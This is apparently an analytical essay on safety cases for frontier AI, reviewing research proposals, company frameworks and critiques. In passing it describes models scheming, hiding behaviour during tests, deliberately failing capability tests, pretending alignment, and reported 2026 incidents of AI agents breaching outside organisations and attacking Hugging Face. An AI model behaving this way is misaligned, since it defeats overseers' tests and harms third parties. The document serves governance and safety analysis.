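Nobody has good evidence on how much safety cases reduce accidents, and Buhl and colleagues, who favor them, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work. They cite research in which most practitioners considered safety cases effective, but people who write or assess them for a living have some interest in thinking so. Habli and colleagues point out that researchers have yet to establish whether most safety activities, not just safety cases, work and are worth the cost.

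Major accidents are too rare to show whether the safety case regulations reduced the risk. Britain began producing gas in the North Sea in 1967, and Piper Alpha was the only platform disaster of its size in the 21 years up to 1988. There has been none in the 33 years since the regulations took effect in 1993. But if the risk had stayed at one such disaster every 21 years, the chance of going 33 years without one would still be about 21 percent (e^(−33/21)).

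A study of smaller accidents, such as gas leaks, would have more data. But Britain also replaced the offshore regulator and required emergency valves on pipelines in the years after Piper Alpha, so researchers could not easily tell how much of any improvement was due to safety cases.

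## Safety cases in AI research and company frameworks

Researchers began proposing safety cases for frontier AI in 2024, although nobody had measured how well the method prevents accidents in other industries. The method's main attraction was its flexibility. A regulator who cannot yet say which tests or safeguards make a model safe can still require the developer to explain why it is safe enough. But unlike a reactor operator, who argues about a known plant on a known site, an AI developer has to argue about a system that millions of people may use in ways nobody planned.

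### Four kinds of argument

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and three co-authors identified four types of argument a developer can make that an AI system is safe. They considered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

The simplest argument is inability, where the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. In a control argument, the developer claims that restrictions around a capable model would prevent it from causing one. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves well. Finally, a developer can defer to AI advisors that have proved credible and judge the model to be safe.

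The argument a developer can use depends on how capable the model is. Inability arguments suit weaker models and stop working as models improve. For example, OpenAI could hardly argue that Astra is incapable of cyberattacks after announcing that the model met its Critical threshold. It is much harder to show that a model is trustworthy, because it may behave well only in situations that resemble its tests, or may behave well in a test because it recognizes it as one.

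A developer that defers to an AI advisor on safety would need a safety case for the advisor too. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to letting AI advisors decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer could meet that objection by having the advisor only estimate the risk and letting people set the limit.

Clymer and colleagues also recommended that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that a deployment is too dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, and that the original idea was to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. But the proposal that the government rejected after the Nimrod review would only have renamed the safety case. Clymer and colleagues' proposal adds a second document by someone who argues the opposite side, which is a fairly direct answer to Leveson's worry about confirmation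 bias.

### How a safety case would inform a decision

Buhl and colleagues describe a three-stage process in which the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and the people responsible for the decision then receive it. Inside a company, one team could write the case and another could review it before senior management decides. A regulator can be both reviewer and decision maker, as in British nuclear licensing.

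They illustrate the idea with a sketch for an invented model that anyone with a free account can use.

| Part of the case | Content of the sketch |
|---|---|
| Scope | How the developer trained the model, who has access, and which safeguards apply, including an AI assistant that reports suspected misuse to staff |
| Objective | A chance of less than 10⁻⁷ a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people |
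| Argument | The model is not capable enough to cause such harm, because it stays below a set of capability limits |
| Evidence | A report on possible risks, expert advice on the limits, test results, an outside red team's report, and a forecast of how the model could improve after release |

The objective is a proper risk threshold, with a severity and a probability, but the evidence is far too weak to support it. By the 3/n rule, establishing by observation that such an event happens less than once in ten million years would take about 30 million years without one. The developer would have to infer a rate that low from the model failing the developer's tests, and nobody in AI knows how to do that convincingly. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be sufficient for a real model.

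The sketch handles change better because it includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and for further training that uses roughly a tenth of the original computing power. Once improvements use up the buffer, the developer has to write a new case. The invented reactor's safety case had a similar rule, which required the operator to keep measuring the control rod channels.

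A frontier safety framework covers a whole company, while a safety case covers one system. Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case must do more than confirm that the company followed its framework. For example, a company can show that it complied by reporting that a model scored below its threshold for biological weapons, but in the safety case it must also explain why a model below that threshold is safe enough to release. If the threshold is too high, that explanation should fail.

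The paper gives arguments both for and against using safety cases in regulation. It argues that the method suits frontier AI because experts cannot yet write reliable rules, developers know more than any regulator, and there are few companies to review. However, review is subjective, so a poor case may pass, and outsiders may not be able to check the regulator's work if the case is confidential. The paper suggests that a government could start by collecting safety cases without the power to block a release, so that its staff could learn how to judge them. After an accident, a regulator could also use an earlier safety case to decide whether the developer had been negligent.

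### The cyber inability template

The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research subject in 2024. One result, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) by Arthur Goemans and colleagues, is a template for arguing that a model lacks the abilities needed to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Its steps are shown below with an invented example.

1. The developer claims that releasing the model does not create an unacceptable cyber risk, because the model lacks the necessary abilities.
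2. The developer lists risk models, which are ways the model could contribute to an attack. One might be that a novice uses it to break into a hospital's network.
3. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks that are easier to test than a real attack. For the hospital, one task might be to find a flaw in a copy of its login software.
4. The developer chooses the test conditions, such as which tools the model can use, how many attempts it gets and whether a person helps it.
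5. The developer runs the tests, and the results become the evidence.

A reviewer reads the chain in reverse. If the model fails the tasks under generous conditions, it probably could not help with the attack on the hospital. If the same is true for every other risk model, and the list of risk models is complete, the original claim holds. The template helps mainly by exposing each of these assumptions to criticism.

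Test results can also look stronger than they are. Suppose the model tries 50 times to find the flaw and fails every time. By the 3/n rule, its true success rate could still be as high as 6 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed (1 − 0.94¹⁰⁰, or 99.8 percent). Attackers can run a model thousands of times at little cost, so failed tests support a claim of inability only if the developer has run very many of them or has found that the model does not come close to succeeding.

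Feakins and colleagues found that the template gives evidence for its claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. If the evidence were a report by experts who had failed to get the model to invent a new kind of attack, the reader would still need a reason to believe that other people would fail too, since nobody can write tests for attacks that nobody has thought of. An explicit argument would have to address that defeater. The claim is also too strong, because safety engineers normally argue that a risk is acceptable, not that it is zero.

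Goemans and colleagues offered the template as a proof of concept. The criticism applies only to one branch of it, and adding an argument and weakening the claim would fix that branch. But AI developers could easily repeat the mistake, because they produce many test results and seldom have to write out what the results prove.

### The BIG argument

Assurance researchers at the University of York start from the system in which a model works and the people it affects. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) criticize research on frontier models for studying a model's abilities apart from any particular use. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects its ethical, social and technical claims, and a grounded one keeps established practices such as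 hazard analysis.

The argument has four linked parts.

| Part | Main question |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Do benefits and risks fall fairly on the people affected? |
| Whole system | Does the system stay safe throughout its life, including when conditions differ from those its designers intended? |
| Model with one purpose | Does the model meet safety requirements that follow from the system's hazards? |
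| General-purpose model | Could the model's abilities lead to unacceptable outcomes? |

In one example, researchers trained a model to recommend doses of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A sudden large change in dose can seriously harm a patient, and the first version recommended such a change in 35 percent of 2,160 cases, compared with 3 percent for doctors. After the researchers gave the model information about the size of each change and penalized large changes during training, the share fell to 8 percent.

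In this example, a reviewer can trace how the danger to the patient led to the requirement, the change in training and the result. The reviewer can also ask why 8 percent is acceptable when it is nearly three times the doctors' rate. Reviewers cannot make such a comparison for most tests of general-purpose models, because those tests involve no patient, ward or doctor.

Habli and colleagues make a similar point about biological weapons. A model that explains how to make one does not cause harm by itself, because someone also needs the intent and the materials. Safeguards can therefore target people and materials as well as the model. But they accept that some abilities, such as hiding behavior during tests, are worrying in any setting. They compare these to common-cause failures, because a weakness in a general-purpose model can affect every product that relies on it.

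For the general-purpose part, they rework the four argument types of Clymer and colleagues. For each dangerous ability, the developer argues either that it cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. They also require the developer to define "unacceptable outcome" and "credible AI advisor". These definitions would help because much of the disagreement about a model's safety could otherwise be about what the terms mean.

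The BIG argument would be hard to apply to a public chatbot because its developer cannot write a separate system argument for every possible use. It would be more practical for the developer to argue about the model and for each hospital or airline to argue about its own system, but this would work only if the developer disclosed the limits and assumptions of its case. A long ethical argument could also obscure the hazards, as the paperwork did in the Nimrod case. Habli and colleagues call for case studies of real systems, and their own examples each illustrate only part of the method.

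### Google DeepMind's changing definition

Google DeepMind has used the term "safety case" since 2024. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* focused on model-level risks, and later versions changed both the definition and the role of a safety case.

| Version | Wording | Role of the safety case | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "safety cases with red-team validation" | Basis for setting a target for the safeguards | The definition names none |
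| February 2025 | Risks "minimised to an appropriate level" | The form of the assessment, before general release | "Appropriate corporate governance body" |
| September 2025 | Risks "reduced to an appropriate level" | The form of the assessment, before any external release and some internal uses | "Appropriate governance function" |
| April 2026 | Risks "reduced to an acceptable level" | A supplement to a residual risk assessment | "Appropriate governance function" |

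To minimize a risk normally means to make it as small as possible, so "minimised to an appropriate level" was muddled. "Reduced" is clearer but requires less. The change from "appropriate" to "acceptable", neither of which is given a numerical value, probably means little, because Google DeepMind (2025) had already used "acceptable" in its announcement of the February version, whose text used "appropriate".

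The change in the safety case's role is more significant. In September 2025, the safeguards assessment was a safety case that the reviewers had to find adequate. Since April 2026, the reviewers have judged a residual risk assessment, and Google adds a "supplemental" safety case only when a model has reached a critical capability level. The practical difference may be small, because the two documents can cover the same considerations. But a safety case is meant to bring all the evidence together in one argument, and if a separate assessment already does this, people might stop relying on the safety case.

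Other changes make the rules stricter. In February 2025, the review applied only before a model became generally available without significant restrictions. In September, Google extended it to all external releases of models at a critical level and to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. In April 2026, the company replaced "large scale" with "high-risk" for internal use, so the rule also covers small projects that could do great harm, such as one to build security systems. But a new exception allows Google to release a model to a few trusted testers without the full capability assessment if its reviewers accept the risk.

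Google also changed its example of good evidence. The September version's example was tests showing that safeguards had made the risk "substantially lower" than it would be without them, which could still leave a very large risk. The April version's example is that attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards, which comes closer to describing a safe outcome.

British nuclear operators must keep their safety cases current, but Google weakened its own commitment to do so in 2025. In February, Google wrote that it "will" update each safety case through red teaming and new research on threats. Since September, its frameworks have used "may" instead.

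Google requires no safety case for models below every capability threshold. It deems their risk acceptable because they should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. Google makes this inability argument once, in its policy, instead of supporting it with evidence for each model. Buhl and colleagues chose this situation for their sketch because a claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous also depends on good tests and a well-placed threshold.

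Google's published example concerns the same kind of claim. In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind described tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. They argued that to scheme successfully, a model must be able to get around oversight (stealth) and to reason about itself and its surroundings (situational awareness). Five of the tests measure stealth and eleven measure situational awareness. The researchers argued that a model that fails them is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm through scheming. None of the models they tested showed worrying levels of either ability.

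This argument is clear enough for a reviewer to challenge. One possible defeater is that a model could fail the tests on purpose, so the developer also has to show that the model was trying. Another is that a model might scheme in a way that the sixteen tests do not measure.

Google's two latest frameworks both cite this paper for an example of a safety case. Yet the April 2026 version does not require a safety case for stealth and situational awareness, because Google placed those abilities in a new lower tier that requires only periodic assessments of the remaining risk. In February 2025, Google wrote that AI developers should prepare a safety case for each risk of this kind. The periodic assessments are still an advance on September 2025, when the whole misalignment section was "illustrative only".

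Every version that names a reviewer names one inside the company. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, describes the update as an improvement overall, but its governance section as thin and its external accountability as limited. Google lists what it may share with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk. The list includes test results and plans for safeguards, but not the safety case.

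### Anthropic's affirmative cases and Risk Reports

Anthropic used different names for similar arguments. From October 2024, its policy required an affirmative argument that was in effect an inability argument. For models able to automate AI research, the policy also required an "affirmative case" that the company had identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. A developer could make that case only with control or trustworthiness arguments, because such a model would be too capable for an inability argument to hold.

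Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, published in November 2024, explored how a developer might argue that a very capable model would not sabotage its work. One sketch relied on studying the model's internal workings, another on restricting and monitoring the model, and the third on what its training had rewarded. The sketches were research exercises and did not justify releasing any real model.

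Since February 2026, Risk Reports have largely filled this role. They have several features of a safety case, particularly the August edition, which supports its conclusion about misaligned models with eight numbered claims. A critic can reject one claim and work out how much of the conclusion depends on it. But a Risk Report covers all of the company's deployed models, and a claim that holds for a chatbot may fail for the same model when it runs unsupervised inside a company's network.

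Anthropic's arrangements for review are stronger than Google's. In May 2026, METR disagreed with one of the first report's conclusions, which is the kind of challenge a safety case is supposed to face. However, METR's review came about three months after the report, and Anthropic did not need METR's agreement to keep its models in use, whereas a British nuclear operator needs permission before starting a plant.

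### OpenAI and the European model report

OpenAI adopted the term later. The capability and safeguards reports under its 2025 framework contained much of the evidence for a safety case, but the company left its internal advisory group to supply the reasoning that connected them. In 2026, OpenAI described safety cases as a new part of its process. Their value will depend on when OpenAI writes them, because a case completed before a training run could change how the company trains the model, while one written between training and release could only change the safeguards or delay the release.

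The main document required by the EU's Code of Practice, the Safety and Security Model Report, is similar in content to a safety case, though the Code does not call it one. A signatory sends the report to the European Commission's AI Office when it puts a model on the market. In it, the signatory must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and describe the safety margins it used. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which are some of the defeaters to its own argument.

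| | Google safety case (April 2026) | Anthropic Risk Report | EU model report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Severe risks from one model at a critical level | All deployed models | Systemic risks from one model |
| Timing | Before external release or high-risk internal use | Every three to six months | At market release, with later updates |
| Reader | Internal governance function | The public, and sometimes an outside reviewer | AI Office |
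| Needs outside approval first | No | No | No |

The model report is the only one of the three that a company must send to a public authority. The AI Office does not approve it before release, although the Commission can later require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Google's rule for reassessing later versions of a model probably reflects this duty, since its wording is very close to the code's.

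### Whether a safety case can set its own target

Khlaaf and Myers West criticize how AI developers redefined "safety case." In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind set "a robustness target" for its safeguards on the basis of a safety case. Khlaaf and Myers West object that this reverses the proper order, in which someone first decides how much risk is acceptable and the safety case then shows that the system stays within that limit.

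Suppose a developer builds a filter that stops 95 percent of dangerous requests, then writes a safety case arguing that 95 percent is a suitable target for this model and its users. The filter could hardly have missed this target, because the developer chose the target after seeing how the filter performed. If a regulator had required 99 percent beforehand, the same filter would have failed.

Google arguably only used the wrong name for necessary work. Someone has to calculate how strong the safeguards must be, given the model's abilities and its users. That calculation produces a target, but it is part of risk analysis. Google dropped the robustness target in February 2025, so the criticism no longer applies to the wording.

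Its substance still applies, because neither Google nor Anthropic publishes a limit for its verdicts, and companies that sign the European code choose their own criteria. Buhl and colleagues included a numerical objective in their sketch, so the format allows one.

Khlaaf and Myers West also objected that Google treated the safety case as a safeguard in its own right. A safety case is an argument, so it does not itself stop an attacker. The 2026 framework mostly corrects this classification. Its glossary lists safety cases under the assessment of residual risk, separately from safeguards such as monitoring and refusal training.

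They also object that developers use vaguely defined methods such as red teaming where a traditional safety case would use fault trees or other systematic searches for failures. This objection is less outdated. Google's latest examples of evidence are automated tests, red teaming and threat research. Some threat research may be just as systematic, but the framework does not require it to be. Fault trees would be most useful for the parts around the model, such as filters, login systems and alerts, because engineers already know how to study their failures.

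Their objection to judging a model without a defined use applies to safety cases too. Buhl and colleagues think a safety case can cover open-ended public use if it describes who has access and under what conditions. Each position seems right for a different kind of danger. A developer arguing about misuse can describe public access quite precisely, including how users register and which requests it monitors. That description would not help a military commander who wants to know how often the model will mistake a bus for an armored vehicle.

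### Safety cases that begin after development

Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that most proposals for AI safety cases concern the decision to deploy a finished model, so developers call a system safe only because they have looked for problems and found none.

In the biological weapons example, the developer would first remove what dangerous material it could from the training data and record that some would remain. It would then train the model to refuse harmful requests, note that this training is imperfect, and add a further method in which the model reasons about safety rules before it answers. Finally, a named person would accept the remaining risk or pay for more protection. The example is useful because it puts the steps in order and records the decisions, but it gives no estimate of the risk that remains at the end.

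The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticize do address development to some extent. Clymer and colleagues write that their method could also apply to decisions about further training, and Buhl and colleagues mention safety cases that begin before a system exists and continue throughout its life. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of this but consider the treatment too brief.

The criticism still applies to the latest company documents. Google applies some safeguards during training, but it can develop a model further without first having to show that its deployment safeguards are adequate. Anthropic repeats its Risk Reports throughout a model's use, which addresses part of the criticism, but the reports start with models that already exist. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for a model at its Critical level, and its new safety cases could go further if the company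 writes them early enough.

The incidents of 2026 make this gap more serious. Anthropic's models breached three outside organizations during evaluations. A safety case limited to customers' use of the models would not have addressed the mistakes in setting up those tests. Developers also need a case for the period when they are still finding out what a model can do, because its safeguards may be incomplete and its abilities are least well known then.

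Feakins and colleagues are less convincing when they object to Clymer and colleagues' proposal to turn safety arguments into fixed standards. They fear that rigid rules would remove the flexibility that makes safety cases useful, but British nuclear regulation combines fixed rules with safety cases. AI regulators could likewise require a few specific measures, such as proof that filters are running on all traffic, and leave the rest to the safety case.

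### The effect on a developer's reasoning

According to Feakins and colleagues, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt believes safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm how people form and test beliefs, and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to argue for release may stop looking for facts that would weaken its argument.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave condemned. They give a similar answer to Bowen and colleagues, who wrote that testing can stop once evaluators have confirmed a single compelling safety case. The Ministry of Defence requires its suppliers to manage safety until the equipment leaves service, so testing continues after a safety case is confirmed.

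This reply defends the method when it is done well, but the Nimrod team's rules also called for careful, continuing analysis. A more useful test is whether the writers are free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. Google defines a safety case as an argument that shows how the company "reduced" severe risks to an acceptable level, so a document that found the risk too high would not qualify. Anthropic's Risk Reports have no required conclusion, and in August 2026 the company used one to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models. Greenblatt's concern therefore applies more strongly to Google's format than to Anthropic's, although Anthropic's employees also have reasons to prefer a low estimate.

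Developers could collect evidence without writing a safety case, as Greenblatt prefers, but someone would still have to decide what the evidence meant. If the developer didn't write down that reasoning, a reviewer such as METR could check the test results but wouldn't know which ones the developer had relied on when it decided to go ahead.

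## Whether AI developers should be held to the original meanings

Critics of a single borrowed term usually want developers to either do the work the term implies or stop using it. Two groups of researchers criticize the borrowing more broadly. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the borrowed vocabulary misleads the people who approve and buy AI systems, while Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases lose their justification if developers leave out the techniques that originally came with them.

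### The charge of "safety revisionism"

No public body has decided how much risk from AI is acceptable. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI developers have stepped in with limits of their own, which they defend by pointing to an arms race with China and to speculative dangers, while keeping the words of safety engineering. They call this "safety revisionism". Reduced to steps, their argument is:

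1. Terms such as "safety case" signal that a developer follows established practice.
2. Developers do not follow that practice.
3. Officials and buyers rely on the signal.
4. The terms therefore mislead them, and unsafe systems may win approval.

Defense buyers could easily read such a signal into the terms. British military suppliers have to write safety cases that meet a fixed definition, so these buyers would naturally expect the same from an AI company. Companies also cite standards directly. OpenAI writes that risk management standards, including ISO 42001, inform its approach to frontier risks. ISO 42001 covers how an organization manages its AI work, but a well-managed company can still release an unsafe model.

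The claim that developers fall short of the original practice has good support, at least for risk limits and outside approval. Khlaaf and Myers West extend it to the word "safety". Engineers use the word to mean freedom from intolerable risk to people and their surroundings. AI developers often mean that a model follows human intentions or lacks dangerous abilities, but a model can meet both conditions and still cause deaths through ordinary errors. Khlaaf and Myers West cite reports that the Israeli military used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages when choosing targets, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic.

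They also see a political drawback to departing from the original meanings. In a 2025 speech, US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and called for reliable power plants instead. Power plants are reliable partly because of safety engineering, so his contrast makes sense only if "safety" means something else.

Later events have weakened part of this criticism. In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West treated autonomous harm by models as speculation. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Tests of what a model can do on its own are now more clearly connected to real harm, though they do not replace an analysis of a particular use.

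The weakest step is the claim that officials rely on the terms. Khlaaf and Myers West write that the terminology "can mislead duty holders", the defense term for people responsible for managing a risk, but they document no case in which it did. They criticize Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate AI models for defense, for testing general capabilities instead of using traditional safety methods. Its successor promised "rapid user-centric experimentation". These officials chose a looser method, but they may have wanted speed and understood what they were giving up. Khlaaf and Myers West also quote a counterexample, the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations.

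Regulators depend on documents that companies write, such as the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May. But the California law and the EU code list what these documents must contain, so an official can check the contents without relying on the company's terminology.

An experiment could test whether the term "safety case" makes government buyers more likely to approve a system. Researchers would give two groups of buyers the same test results, titled "safety case" for one group and "summary of tests" for the other, and ask whether they would approve the system. If both groups approved it equally often, the term would probably have little influence. Procurement records that cited a company's "safety case" as a reason for approval would be evidence that the term does influence buyers.

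Without such evidence, the argument shows that the terms could mislead people, which is reason enough for care in military purchasing. Khlaaf and Myers West's main proposal is broader, asking civil society, legislators and judges to agree on how much risk is acceptable. They concede that this could take decades.

### The argument from precedent

Feakins and colleagues reconstruct the original argument for recommending safety cases for AI. They say it was that safety-critical industries have used safety cases and offer useful techniques that AI developers can adapt, so AI developers should use safety cases too. But if developers adapt none of the relevant techniques, the experience of other industries no longer supports the recommendation.

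An aircraft maker builds its safety case throughout development, so its experience provides little evidence about an argument that an AI developer writes after training a model. Similarly, if a ten-day course of a drug cured most patients in a trial, a clinic that gives the drug for two days cannot cite the trial as proof that its treatment works.

Nobody has measured how many accidents safety cases prevent, whereas drug trials measure whether patients recover. It is therefore unclear which parts of the safety case method matter, and AI developers might have left out essential parts or useless ones.

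The argument's condition is also not met, because AI researchers have adopted some of the techniques. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that every paper they surveyed draws on safety engineering in some form. The argument would be better if it said that each omitted technique weakens the support from other industries. But that version needs a standard for how much is enough, and Feakins and colleagues do not give one.

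Feakins and colleagues expect some techniques to transfer. A developer could keep a hazard log, which lists each known danger and who is dealing with it, and could name the person who accepts the remaining risk. Industry standards could define levels of protection, as they do for cars. They are less hopeful about formal methods, in which engineers prove mathematically that software meets its specification, because these methods already struggle with programs much simpler than a large neural network.

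Safety cases can also be justified without precedent. Buhl and colleagues begin from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. That would be reasonable even if no nuclear operator had ever written a safety case. The principle supports asking for a written argument, but gives no reason to call it a safety case. Feakins and colleagues similarly conclude that developers who carry over none of the techniques should describe what they do in other words.

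### The case for letting the terms change

Engineers have long changed the meanings of their terms. Reactor designers adapted "defense in depth" from military use, and network engineers later drew on both uses. Official standards also define "risk" differently. ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. ISO 14971, for medical devices, defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It seems unfair to hold AI developers to one original meaning when safety engineers use several.

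This history also suggests that AI developers can change the details of a borrowed term as long as they keep the part that provides the protection. Reactor designers dropped the trenches but kept the idea that when one line of defense fails, another must hold.

Developers can also reply that they publish their own definitions. Google, for example, defines "safety case" in its glossary. But this reply covers only the terms that developers define. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five company frameworks with international standards and found that they tend to leave even their definition of risk implicit.

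The most serious practical objection is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use. Safety engineers start by describing a system's surroundings and the hazards in them, but a model's developer may not know whether a customer will use it in a bank or a clinic. Bloomfield and Rushby, who want much more rigor from AI developers, accept this difficulty. They add that engineers normally check a system against a detailed specification, which is hard for a model because nobody understands in detail how it works. It might therefore be impossible for any developer to apply the complete original method.

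The objection is weaker when a developer uses its own models. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, a company knows the purpose and setting of its internal deployments. It also controls the computers on which it trains and tests its models, where some of the most serious incidents of 2026 began.

Finally, a loose first version of a policy may improve. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that companies may update their policies as they learn more about the risks. Two examples from 2025 and 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether such updates bring improvement.

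OpenAI's 2025 framework did not require a safety case. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. 卜 describes the proposed checks in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team would write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Training would stop automatically if staff did not acknowledge a priority safety alert in time.

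These are improvements because the dissenting report directly counters confirmation bias and the veto gives the review practical effect. However, the reviewers all work for OpenAI, and The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model.

Anthropic loosened the standard in its "affirmative case". *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the 2025 wording, which required the company to reduce the main risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels". In the Risk Reports that followed in 2026, the company can accept a large risk if the benefits are also large. The newer policy sometimes requires outside review, so it is not weaker in every respect.

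Better understanding does not fully explain either change. OpenAI made its change after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic attributed its less binding approach partly to competitive pressure. The offshore oil industry also tightened its rules after an accident, but the government made those rules compulsory, whereas OpenAI can still relax its guidelines at any time.

### Positions between the two sides

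Bloomfield and Rushby have spent decades assessing critical systems such as flight controls. They think AI developers should answer the questions that safety engineers ask, even where the usual methods do not fit.

| Question | Problem they see in frontier AI | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system? | Developers look at the model and leave out its users and surroundings | Include them, and work with the companies that build products on the model |
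| How good does it have to be? | Developers focus on a few worst cases without explaining the choice | Assess hazards openly across a range of typical uses |
| How does the danger affect development? | Methods for everyday software do not achieve extreme reliability | Put independent checks and backups around the model |
| How much should we trust it? | Red teaming and similar tests give very low confidence | Look for contrary evidence and state how confident the assessors are |

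They expect AI assurance to go wrong by addressing the wrong risks, using techniques too weak for the risks, or failing to explain its claims to the public.

A focus on catastrophes could lead developers to address the wrong risks, because small harms add up. If an assistant had a billion conversations a day and gave dangerous medical advice in one of every million, there would be 1,000 cases a day. None of them would reach a framework's threshold for severe harm.

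Bloomfield and Rushby criticize developers for using weak techniques, such as relying on further training to correct a model, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. They prefer a separate "guard", a simple and well-tested program that checks what the model does. Operators already protect reactors this way, using a few measurements such as temperature and pressure without a detailed picture of the core. An AI agent that pays bills could have a guard that blocks any payment above $1,000 without a person's approval. Engineers could test the guard thoroughly even if they did not understand the model.

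Guards work best when checking an action is easier than choosing it. A program can check the size of a payment, but it is much harder to judge whether an answer about biology would help someone make a weapon. The sandboxes and network barriers that OpenAI described in November 2026 are closer to what Bloomfield and Rushby wanted, because they limit what a model can reach whatever actions it attempts.

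Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measured claim, such as "testers made 1,000 attempts and none succeeded", from a useful one, such as "criminals will not get past the safeguards". The second follows from the first only if a tested theory connects the testers' attempts with those of real criminals. Bloomfield and Rushby think AI evaluation lacks such theories. They also worry that companies writing their first framework will feel pressure to copy existing ones instead of thinking about the problem independently.

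Ziosi and colleagues suggest that companies and standards bodies should learn from each other. Their memo, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and partner organizations, covers the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some of its authors work at SaferAI, which also scored the frameworks, so the memo is not a fully independent check on SaferAI's findings.

The memo notes that "risk evaluation" and "evaluation" are easy to confuse. In risk management, "risk evaluation" means comparing a risk with a limit to decide whether it is acceptable. AI developers use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model, which is part of the earlier step of analyzing the risk. A company that has "completed its evaluations" may therefore have measured the model's abilities without deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

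Ziosi and colleagues find that companies rarely explain in their frameworks why they chose a threshold or how test scores translate into the likelihood and severity of harm. It is also unclear whether thresholds for different dangers represent similar levels of risk. For example, a company might require the same approval for a model that passes its "high" threshold in biology and one that passes its "high" threshold in cybersecurity, although one could be 100 times as risky as the other.

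But frameworks also contain useful practices that general risk management standards rarely cover. Some companies use early tests that need few resources to decide when a model needs a deeper assessment, and some provide for outside testing. Standards bodies also work slowly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026. Ziosi and colleagues therefore recommend new standards that combine the frameworks' practices with those of general risk management, with a stated definition of risk, reasons for each threshold and a link from thresholds to likelihood and severity.

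### Three remedies

Developers could respond to the criticism by adopting the full method, publishing a definition in which they admit what is missing, or using another word.

Feakins and colleagues apply the full method to a safety case. Their example starts with the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, then considers two dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to be aligned. For each danger, the developer gives arguments and evidence from development, deployment and the period after release, so a reader can see which stage has no evidence.

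The remaining risk would still need a limit. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the rate of scheming in tests from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. If a company's agents met 10,000 similar situations a day, a 1 percent rate would mean 100 incidents a day, and someone would have to decide whether to accept them.

Human extinction is a harder case. Feakins and colleagues note that its severity might count as infinite, which would make even a tiny probability of it an infinite risk. They suggest the British ALARP rule ("as low as reasonably practicable"), but no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite risk. To apply the full method, the developer would first have to choose a finite value for extinction, and that choice is difficult and contestable. If only the roughly 8 billion people alive today are counted, a one-in-a-million chance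 of extinction equals 8,000 expected deaths. At £2 million per death, a precaution that removed this risk would be worth at least £16 billion.

A definition of defense in depth could usefully state what has not been measured. OpenAI describes defense in depth as multiple layers that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". The company could add two sentences: "We have not measured how often these layers fail together. Do not multiply their failure rates." This would take almost no effort and would warn readers against the most likely mistake. Outsiders could also use the warning to check progress, since OpenAI could delete it only after doing the measurement.

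Companies can easily leave out such warnings when they use a term again. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Seven weeks later, OpenAI said it had "introduced new processes such as safety cases", in a sentence without that qualification. A warning is more useful if it appears wherever a company uses the term to justify a decision.

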